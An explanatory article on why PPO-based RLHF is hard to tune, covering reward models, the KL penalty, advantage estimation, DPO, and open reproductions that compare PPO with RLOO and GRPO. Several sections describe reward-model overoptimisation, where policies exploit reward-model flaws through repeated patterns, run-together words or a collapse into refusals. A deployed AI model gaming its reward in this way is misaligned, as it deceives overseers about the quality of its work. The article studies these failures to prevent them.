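# Why PPO-based reinforcement learning from human feedback is hard to tune: reward model quality, prompt choice and pretraining regularisation

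## How training with a reward model and PPO works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits aims such as helpfulness or a readable style, which people can recognise when comparing two answers but can't write down as a formula. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summarisation, and it became widely known in late 2022 with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

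In the classic form, a *reward model* gives each answer a score that stands in for human judgement. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. PPO has many settings, several of which interact. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler rival that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) noted that the best-known products at the time, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO, while the top results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO. One possible explanation is that PPO does well only when it is well tuned.

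### From a pretrained model to a reward model

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that comes mostly from the web. Given a question, it may continue the text as a web page would. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B continuing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then rambling about governors, senators and federal funds.

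The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate good answers that people have written to a set of prompts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with about 13,000 prompts for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, whose three-step pipeline became standard.

The second step is to collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A *preference pair* is two responses to one prompt, with a label marking the better one. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 such pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36. They collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

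To build the reward model, developers usually take the SFT model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. Call that number R(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x. The link between scores and human choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

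Suppose the first response scores 1.2 and the second 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so these scores imply a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. Training lowers the negative log-likelihood of the labels, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other:

$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second, in which case the update pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same result. Because this leaves the scores with no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written answers averaged 0.

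The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.4% on pairs from labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% on pairs from other labellers. Their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so much of the remaining error is probably disagreement between people, which extra training would not remove. Training for several passes over the same comparisons quickly overfitted the model.

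### The objective, and a reward for every token

In the third step the language model gets prompts without answers (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT) and writes its own responses. From here on it goes by the name *policy*, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the rule gives a probability π(y | x) to each possible response. PPO adjusts the policy to maximise

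$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from a frozen *reference model*, usually the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. We can estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient β scales the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

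The penalty is needed because the reward model's score is only an estimate of quality. Without it, PPO could train the model to produce any text that scores highly, however strange. Lambert lists some symptoms from runs that went wrong: repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. This problem is called *overoptimisation*, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stays flat or falls.

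A language model writes one token at a time, and PPO treats each token as a separate action with its own reward. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write that reward out. Every token carries its own share of the KL charge, and the reward model's score arrives only on the last one:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

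Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens written so far. For example, given a prompt asking for the capital of France, a policy might answer in four tokens: "It", "is", "Paris" and a full stop. The log-probabilities and values below are invented. In this example, β is 0.05 and the reward model scores the whole response at 1.2.

| Token | Log-prob., policy | Log-prob., reference | Reward $r_t$ | Return $G_t$ | Value $V_t$ | Advantage $G_t - V_t$ |
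|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | −0.50 | −0.70 | −0.010 | 1.150 | 0.80 | 0.350 |
| is | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.000 | 1.160 | 0.80 | 0.360 |
| Paris | −0.40 | −1.40 | −0.050 | 1.160 | 0.70 | 0.460 |
| . | −0.30 | −0.10 | 1.210 | 1.210 | 1.15 | 0.060 |

The policy gave "Paris" a probability of 67%, against 25% under the reference model. The log-probabilities differ by 1.0, so the penalty is 0.05. The policy gave the full stop a lower probability than the reference model did, so that token earns a small bonus of 0.01. A single token can have a negative penalty, but the average penalty over all the responses the policy might write is never negative. The four rewards add up to 1.15, which is the score of 1.2 minus a total penalty of 0.05.

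Whether 0.05 is large depends on how widely the scores spread, which varies between reward models. In principle, then, choosing β requires looking at the reward model. Ivison and colleagues did not rescale their scores and found their runs fairly robust to differences in range, so the dependence may be weaker in practice than the formula suggests.

### Advantages and the clipped loss

A reward of 1.21 on the last token does not show which tokens contributed to it, so PPO trains another network, the *value model* (or critic), to predict the total reward still to come from a partial response. In the table, the return $G_t$ is the reward received from token $t$ onwards, and $V_t$ is the value model's prediction just before that token. The *advantage*, $G_t - V_t$, is how much the return exceeded the prediction. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability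 of those with a negative one.

Most implementations use a smoothed version called generalised advantage estimation. It starts from the prediction error at each step, $\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$, where the value after the last token is zero. Writing "is" lowered the prediction from 0.80 to 0.70, so its δ is −0.10. Writing "Paris" raised the prediction from 0.70 to 1.15 but incurred a penalty of 0.05, so its δ is 0.40. A token's advantage is its own δ plus the later ones, each multiplied by λ once for every step of distance. At λ = 0, "Paris" gets most of the credit and "is" gets a negative advantage. At λ = 1, the advantages match the last column of the table. Ivison and colleagues used λ = 0.95, which here gives the four tokens advantages of 0.307, 0.334, 0.457 and 0.060.

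With a low λ, the estimates depend more on the value model's predictions, which makes them less noisy but carries over the model's mistakes. Raising λ gives more weight to the outcome of one sampled response, which is noisy. A bad value model produces a bad learning signal in both cases, which is one reason some later algorithms drop the value model. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), for example, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average.

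Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) to keep one batch of samples from moving the policy too far. The algorithm works in rounds. The current policy writes a batch of responses, the program stores the log-probability of every token at that moment, and one or more gradient steps follow. PPO tracks how far each token's probability has moved since the sampling, and maximises

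$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its present parameters, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, and ε is usually 0.2. The ratio starts at 1. Suppose that after a few steps the log-probability of "Paris" has risen from −0.40 to −0.15, so the ratio is $e^{0.25}$, about 1.28. With the table's advantage of 0.46, the unclipped term is 0.59 and the clipped term is 0.55. PPO takes the smaller term, which stays constant if the probability rises further, so this token contributes no more gradient until the next batch. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient stops once the ratio has fallen below 0.8. If a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the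 minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still corrects it.

The denominator of the ratio is the token's probability under the policy that produced the sample, which *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the behaviour policy. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same ratio. Some papers write it loosely, and Ivison and colleagues put the reference model in the denominator. Lambert notes in his example code that the old log-probabilities come from the moment of sampling and that the reference model enters only through the KL penalty. If a program used the reference model in the ratio, the ratio for "Paris" would be $e^{1.0}$, about 2.7, before the first update. The loss would then give that token no push, because it could not push any token's probability higher once it was 20% above its SFT value.

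The clip limits how far the policy moves on one batch, and the KL penalty limits how far it drifts over the whole run. How much the clip matters depends on the number of gradient steps per batch. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 responses into eight minibatches and took a step on each, while Ivison and colleagues took a single step on each batch of 64. With a single step, the ratio is still exactly 1 when the gradient is computed, so the clip has no effect and PPO reduces to an ordinary policy gradient with a value model.

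### DPO: the same objective without the loop

DPO starts from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt x. PPO is then trying to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into the task of minimising the sum of $\pi(y \mid x)\,[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - R/\beta]$. Now define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the score and rescaling so that everything adds up to 1:

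$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting it in turns the quantity to minimise into KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The log Z(x) term does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum.

Nobody can compute it directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards and gives the score in terms of the optimal policy:

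$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels. Putting this expression into the reward model loss, with the policy under training in place of π\*, gives DPO's loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

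The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against the reference model's. In effect, the policy is its own reward model, and the pairs it currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight in the gradient.

DPO therefore avoids the separate reward model, the value model and all sampling during training. For a policy of 13 billion parameters and a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, Ivison and colleagues report that DPO took nine hours, while PPO took three days plus roughly ten hours to train the reward model. Generating responses accounted for more than 95% of PPO's time. DPO still requires choosing β and a learning rate, and Lambert recalls that it caught on only after people found that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. It also learns only from the pairs in its dataset, even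 if the policy has since become likely to write different responses.

### Why errors compound

In supervised training, the examples are fixed, so if one update goes slightly wrong, the next batch contains the same kind of data as before and can correct the error. In PPO, the policy generates its own training data, so a bad update also affects the data used for later updates.

A reward model might slightly overrate answers that begin by restating the question. When the policy writes a few of these by chance, they get positive advantages, and PPO makes them more likely. The next batch contains more of them, so they account for more of the next update. The formula for π\* shows how far this could go. At the optimum with β = 0.05, overrating a response by 0.1 multiplies its odds against a correctly scored one by $e^{2}$, about 7. An error of 0.5 multiplies them by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A run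 of limited length moves towards this optimum but may not reach it.

The reward model becomes less reliable as PPO changes the policy, because the responses it scores look less and less like its training data. Ouyang and colleagues used comparisons of responses that came mostly from their SFT models, so held-out accuracy measures how well the reward model judges responses of that kind. Xu and colleagues note that a reward model may give high values to unfamiliar responses. They argue that DPO has a related weakness, since it can shift probability to responses that appear in none of the training pairs. One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Meta gathered the preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, but this approach is slow and expensive.

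The value model has to keep learning because the policy whose returns it predicts changes with every batch. When its predictions lag behind the policy, the advantage estimates become unreliable and training can become unstable.

Even when the reward model makes no mistakes, the policy can lose skills that the score does not measure, because the objective contains no term for them. Ouyang and colleagues found that their PPO models did worse than GPT-3, the pretrained model they started from, on reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this loss of general skills from preference training an *alignment tax*, and reduced it by mixing ordinary next-word training on pretraining text into the PPO updates.

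A poor run is hard to diagnose because the cause could be the reward model, the prompts, β or the value model. The reward model score usually rises in both good and overoptimised runs, so a user cannot use it to distinguish them. A user also cannot settle these choices one at a time. For example, Ivison and colleagues found that β = 0.05 suited their 13-billion-parameter reward model, while their 70-billion-parameter model did better at 0.0325.

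The table lists the main things a PPO user must set or supply, with the choices made in InstructGPT (2022) and in 2024 experiments by Ivison and colleagues, who worked mainly at the Allen Institute for AI.

| Choice | What it controls | Ouyang and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Which responses count as good, and which mistakes PPO can exploit | 6 billion parameters, for policies of every size | 13 or 70 billion parameters |
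| Prompts | The situations in which the policy practises | About 31,000 from customers | Up to about 61,000 in the main comparison, from the preference datasets |
| β | How far the policy may drift from the reference model | 0.02 | 0.05, or 0.0325 with the larger reward model |
| Learning rate | How far each gradient step moves the parameters | Constant after a warm-up of 10 rounds | 1 × 10⁻⁶ at its peak |
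| Batch size | How noisy each update is, and how stale the samples become | 512, in minibatches of 64 | 64, in one step |
| Value model start | How good the advantages are early in the run | From the reward model | From the reward model |
| Pretraining mix | How much general skill the policy keeps | Eight pretraining examples per PPO response, gradient weight 27.8 | None |

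## Keeping PPO stable: what open reproductions found

When ChatGPT appeared, there was little open code for running PPO on a language model, and groups outside the large laboratories had to find their own working settings. Two of these groups described their findings in detail, one at Fudan University in Shanghai in 2023 and one led from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in 2024. The models they trained are small and dated now, but later researchers ran into similar failures, even when they used no reward model.

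### Plain PPO at Fudan

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, ran PPO on a Chinese SFT model of 7 billion parameters, with about 20,000 prompts for helpfulness and 8,000 for harmlessness. Plain PPO went well by the usual measures, as the reward model's score rose and the training loss stabilised. But when people and GPT-4 compared the responses with the SFT model's, higher scores did not correspond to better responses. The policy had settled into a few fixed patterns that the reward model overrated. Zheng and colleagues call this form of overoptimisation *pattern collapse*.

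The problem did show up in other measurements. The KL divergence from the SFT model climbed and the responses grew longer. Their perplexity fell, as one would expect from a model that keeps repeating a formula. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 2 means the policy was about as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. The distribution of scores kept its shape while training was stable and grew a long tail after the collapse.

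A program can plot all of these during a run without any human labels. Interpreting them still takes some judgement, because length and perplexity also shifted early in the runs that stayed stable.

The team then tested the tricks people had proposed for PPO, mostly in games and robotics, and combined the useful ones into a recipe called PPO-max.

| Part of PPO-max | What it does | What the tests showed |
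|---|---|---|
| Reward normalisation and clipping | Subtracts the running mean of past scores, divides by their standard deviation and cuts off extreme values | Steadier at first, but with a cut-off of 0.3 the warning signs still grew |
| KL penalty on each token | Charges for moving away from the SFT model | Stable in longer runs, at a coefficient of 0.05 |
| Value model pretraining | Trains the value model alone before the policy starts to change | A smoother start |
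| Value loss clipping | Limits how much one update can change the value model's predictions | Conflicted with advantage clipping |
| Gradient clipping | Caps the size of each update | No clear difference |
| Small sample buffer | Keeps the updates close to the policy that wrote the samples | The opposite extreme caused trouble only late in training |
| Pretraining mix | Adds ordinary next-word training | A smaller loss of general skills |

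The KL penalty seems to matter most. Clipping the rewards only delayed the collapse, and dividing them by their standard deviation without clipping did not help. Zheng and colleagues note that Anthropic had used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and seen no significant effect. The two results need not conflict, since 0.001 is fifty times smaller than the Fudan value and may have been too small to have an effect.

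An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out, could also stabilise training, but changing its clipping threshold by 10% made runs fail. The team advised against using the bonus.

The "opposite extreme" in the table uses the reference model in the denominator of PPO's ratio, instead of the policy that generated the samples. Combined with the KL penalty, this made training steadier but the final policy worse, as PPO's clipping would suggest.

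With every part in place, training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts about harmful topics, human judges preferred the PPO-max model's response 62% of the time and the SFT model's 5% of the time. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. These comparisons show that the whole recipe improved on SFT, but they provide little evidence about the separate parts. The evidence for each part comes from training curves in short runs on a subset of the Chinese data. Zheng and colleagues also say they aimed for stability more than for the best final model.

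They noted in passing that PPO worked poorly when they started from a reward model trained for 200 steps, even though that model was already about as accurate as after a full pass through the data. They concluded that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model.

### Rebuilding OpenAI's summariser

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work, which used human feedback to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Summaries are a good test case because they are short and fairly easy to judge. The team trained open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds for each size and one learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for every stage. They listed more than 20 implementation details. About six look most likely to decide whether a run works, and several concern the special token that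 marks the end of a response.

Many programs also use the end token to pad short sequences, so that every sequence in a batch has the same length. The SFT loss ignores padding, so it ignores the end token too, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their final models learned to end their summaries.

The end token also matters for the reward model, whose loss trains the score only at that position. The outputs at other positions are nearly always negative and are not valid scores. A summary that reaches the 53-token limit without an end token therefore has no valid score, and the program gives it −1. This works as a penalty only if ordinary summaries score higher than −1, which depends on where the zero point is set. The team shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, as OpenAI had done.

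In all three stages, Huang and colleagues also turned off dropout, a common training technique that disables random parts of a network. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a different probability each time. PPO's ratio, which should be exactly 1 before the first update, is then off, and the KL estimate becomes unreliable.

They also started the value model from the reward model, to get better advantages early in the run.

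The last of the six details is reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each minibatch by their standard deviation. The team compared runs with and without it and found that whitening produced shorter summaries that were preferred less often, though summaries of equal length did about equally well in both. The team justifies the other five details mainly by how the algorithm works.

With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and win rates rose with model size. PPO's summaries were longer than the SFT model's, and longer summaries won more often, but PPO still beat SFT among summaries of similar length.

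Two of the four runs with the 1-billion-parameter model failed. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, yet their total reward was higher than that of the other runs, even after the KL penalty. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, and the policy had started to run words together without spaces. The smallest reward model was also the least accurate, at 63% on held-out pairs against 69% for the largest, so it was probably easier to exploit. But all four runs used the same settings and differed only in the random seed, so someone who trained only one model could have concluded either that the settings work or that they don't.

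### A smaller β that gave a lower reward

In theory, lowering β should never lower the score that PPO finally reaches. Take two coefficients, β₁ < β₂. Let S₁ and S₂ be the average scores of the best policies under each, and K₁ and K₂ their KL divergences from the reference model. Each policy is the best for its own coefficient, so

$$S_1 - \beta_1 K_1 \ge S_2 - \beta_1 K_2, \qquad S_2 - \beta_2 K_2 \ge S_1 - \beta_2 K_1$$

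Adding these gives (β₂ − β₁)(K₁ − K₂) ≥ 0, so K₁ is at least as large as K₂. The first inequality then shows that S₁ is at least as large as S₂.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about the loss of general skills, but an appendix describes tuning PPO on OpenLLaMA, a model with 3 billion parameters. Between 0.3 and 0.05, a smaller β led to a higher reward, as expected. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching a higher reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. This pattern appeared across more than 20 runs.

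The symptoms differed from those at Fudan. The policy suddenly began refusing to answer or stopping mid-sentence, its responses got shorter, and the reward model's score dropped. A monitor that flags growing length and rising reward would miss this failure.

The inequalities compare two finished policies, but PPO has to reach its final policy through thousands of noisy updates. A small β does little to pull the policy back after a batch of bad advantages has moved it in the wrong direction. It also lets the policy change faster, so the value model has more trouble tracking it, and the value model's errors make the next advantages worse. The falling score supports this kind of explanation, because the score should have stayed high if PPO had only found a flaw in the reward model.

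Lin and colleagues found in their logs that the value model's loss rose sharply before the collapse or at the same time. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the value model's errors would also jump if the policy broke first. Raising, lowering and varying the value model's learning rate did not help much. It helped more to go back to the policy from three iterations before the collapse, start a fresh value model, and train only that model for one iteration before continuing. Training still tended to collapse again within 10 to 20 iterations, but it reached a much higher reward first. Because this method also resets the policy, it can't show whether the policy or the value model caused the collapse.

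The value 0.05 is not a general threshold, since InstructGPT trained successfully at 0.02. Other settings also mattered for Lin and colleagues: batches of 128 and of 2,048 were both unstable, and they settled on 512. (Xu and colleagues later tested batch size and advantage normalisation directly.)

### How much of the reward reaches an early token

The value model's job gets harder as responses get longer. With a discount factor γ included, the sum for generalised advantage estimation is

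$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where T is the position of the last token. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less, and work on language models usually sets it to 1, which means no discount. If we also leave out the KL charges, so that the only reward is the score R at the end, the sum rearranges to

$$\hat A_t + V_t = \lambda^{T-t} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1}\, V_{t+l}$$

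The left side is the estimated return from token t. The right side is a weighted average of the actual score and the value model's predictions at later tokens, with weights that add up to 1.

With the common setting λ = 0.95, the score's direct weight is about 7% for the first token of a 53-token summary, 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) for a token 100 places before the end, and 5 × 10⁻²³ for a token a thousand places before the end. In the 100-place case, the other 99.4% comes from the value model's predictions, and more than half of the total comes from the next 14 tokens.

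The score can still influence early tokens indirectly. Training adjusts later predictions towards the score and earlier predictions towards the later ones, so the information moves back towards the start over many updates. This works only if the intermediate predictions are reasonably good, and in many implementations the value model trains on these same estimates.

### Long reasoning without a reward model

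By 2025, many developers were training models to write thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before answering. The reward often came from an automatic check of the final answer. At ByteDance, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied PPO in this setting in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* They trained Qwen2.5 32B mainly on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty.

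Plain PPO failed almost at once. Responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The checker scored only the final answer, so a reward model biased towards short reasoning could not have caused this. Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to the value model and to two common practices.

Practitioners often initialise the value model from a reward model. A reward model is trained to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model's output was about −4.9 after the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the end. A value model copied from it would predict a very low return at the start of nearly every response. With λ = 1, the early tokens of that summary would get an advantage of about 5.5, whatever they were. Yuan and colleagues measured advantages by token position and found the same pattern, with the largest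 positive values near the start. They argue that this pushes the policy towards shorter responses.

The other habit is to train the value model with λ = 0.95, so that early tokens hardly feel the final reward.

Each problem has a fix. The first, *value pretraining*, freezes the policy before PPO begins, samples responses from it, and trains the value model on the actual outcomes. About 100 steps worked best, and both 50 and 150 gave lower accuracy. The second fix sets λ to 1 for training the value model and slightly below 1 for computing the policy's advantages. The team called the combination VC-PPO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

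| Method | 8,000-token context | 16,000-token context |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6 | – |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| Pretraining, without separate λ settings | 29.4 | – |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.8 |

At the same context length, the rise is from 5.6 to 41.9, which is very large. The paper's introduction describes a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but those figures come from different context lengths. The published results include no run that uses separate λ settings without pretraining, so it is hard to say how much each fix contributes on its own.

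The open reproductions had already raised the question of how to initialise the value model. Zheng and colleagues called the reward model a "less-than-perfect choice" for this and recommended pretraining the value model. But in their experiments, starting from the reward model or the SFT model gave similar final results, and Huang and colleagues got good results starting from the reward model without pretraining the value model. Response length probably explains the difference. In a 53-token summary, the value model can correct its errors before they do damage. In a response of several thousand tokens, the errors add up over many more tokens and the true reward is further away.

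### Doing without the value model

The value model causes so much trouble that it may be better to remove it from PPO. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), at the language model company Cohere, argued for this in *Back to Basics*. They argued that PPO's safeguards come from games and robotics, where a policy starts random and a bad update can ruin it. A language model has already been through pretraining and SFT, and at each step it puts most of its probability on a few tokens. In their runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

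They went back to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992. It treats the whole response as one action and follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where R now includes the KL charge and b is a baseline, for example the average reward so far. Subtracting b makes the gradient less noisy. It does not change the gradient's average, as long as b does not depend on the response y, because the average of ∇ log π is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1.

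RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses a better baseline. It samples k responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

If four responses score 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the best one's advantage is 0.8, because the other three average 0.4. The remaining advantages, calculated the same way, are 0, −0.27 and −0.53. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used for its reasoning model R1, is similar, but it subtracts the average of the whole group, 0.6. Its original form also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio.

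Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data, using Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B. They used GPT-4 to judge the models' outputs against the summaries or the preferred responses in the datasets. The table shows the win rates in per cent.

| Method | Value model | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
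| Token-level policy gradient, λ = 1 | Yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | No | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | No | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | No | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | No | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO beat PPO throughout the table, by more than 30 points in the last column. But that PPO run looks broken, because its dialogue responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. A sharp drop in length is the symptom that Lin and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both describe. Huang and colleagues got a win rate of nearly 80% from PPO on the same summarisation task with the same size of Pythia, although they used a different judge, which makes the two figures hard to compare. The table is therefore good evidence that RLOO is easier to get right, but weaker evidence that it beats a PPO run that works.

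The second row is perhaps more informative, because it still has a value model. With λ = 1, the value model's prediction serves only as a baseline, so its errors add noise without changing the average gradient. With a lower λ, the predictions for later tokens become part of the estimated return, so their errors also change the average gradient. In the Llama experiment, moving to λ = 1 and dropping the clip raised the win rate from 32.0% to 52.3%.

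Yuan and colleagues got the opposite result for the policy's λ, with 41.9% accuracy at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Their value model was already well trained by then, so its predictions added less error, and the returns of very long responses are noisy enough that reducing the noise was worthwhile. The best λ seems to depend on how good the value model is.

PPO may need four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. RLOO and GRPO remove the value model, but someone still has to supply a reward, choose prompts, and set the learning rate and β. GRPO needs no reward model when an automatic check supplies the reward, as in mathematics, and an overview, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), describes it this way in general. For helpfulness or style, however, GRPO needs a reward model as much as PPO does, and its policy can exploit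 that model's mistakes in the same way. Ahmadian and colleagues state that they did not study overoptimisation.

The group methods also have drawbacks. They need several responses to every prompt, and generating responses already takes most of the time in PPO. If all the responses in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Every token in a response also gets the same advantage, so a wrong step in a solution that happens to end correctly is reinforced as much as the correct steps. A value model in principle allows different advantages for those steps, which is why Yuan and colleagues thought PPO was worth repairing.

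In their 2025 results, GRPO did far better than plain PPO, 35.8% against 5.6%, but the repaired PPO beat GRPO by 6 points with the shorter context and 10 with the longer one. The team that designed the repair ran the comparison, using one base model and mostly one kind of problem. They also used a reward that the policy could not easily exploit, so the results don't show which method would do better with a learned reward model.

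## PPO against DPO once PPO is tuned: the Tsinghua study

In early 2024, DPO led on academic benchmarks, but ChatGPT and Claude reportedly used PPO. The benchmarks could not settle which algorithm was better, because the leading models differed in many other ways. *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, attributed the success of two open DPO models, Zephyr and Tulu, to their data and a hyperparameter search. It added that nobody knew PPO's limits, because PPO was so tricky to work with.

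Xu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, asked whether PPO did badly on benchmarks because people ran it badly. They looked for the settings PPO needs to work well, examined DPO's loss for weaknesses, and then compared the two methods on dialogue and programming tasks.

### What PPO needed on coding problems

APPS is a collection of programming problems at several levels of difficulty. The table shows results on the introductory level as pass@5, the share of problems for which at least one of the model's five programs passes every test. The reward during training also came from test cases, so PPO used no learned reward model here. Each PPO row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

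| Training | Problems solved (%) | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | – |
| Baseline PPO | 18.0 | −20.6 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1 | +20.1 |
| + large batch | 42.3 | +4.2 |
| + moving-average reference model | 44.4 | +2.1 |

Baseline PPO solved fewer than half as many problems as the model it started from.

*Advantage normalisation* subtracts the batch's mean advantage from every advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the value model's estimates are too high for every token, and four tokens get advantages of −0.1, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.9. PPO would then lower the probability of all four, including the best. After normalisation the advantages become 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37, so PPO raises the probability of the better two. The division also keeps the size of the updates steady when the range of the rewards changes. Normalisation takes one line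 of code and accounts for most of the improvement in the table, but it only brought PPO back to about the level of SFT.

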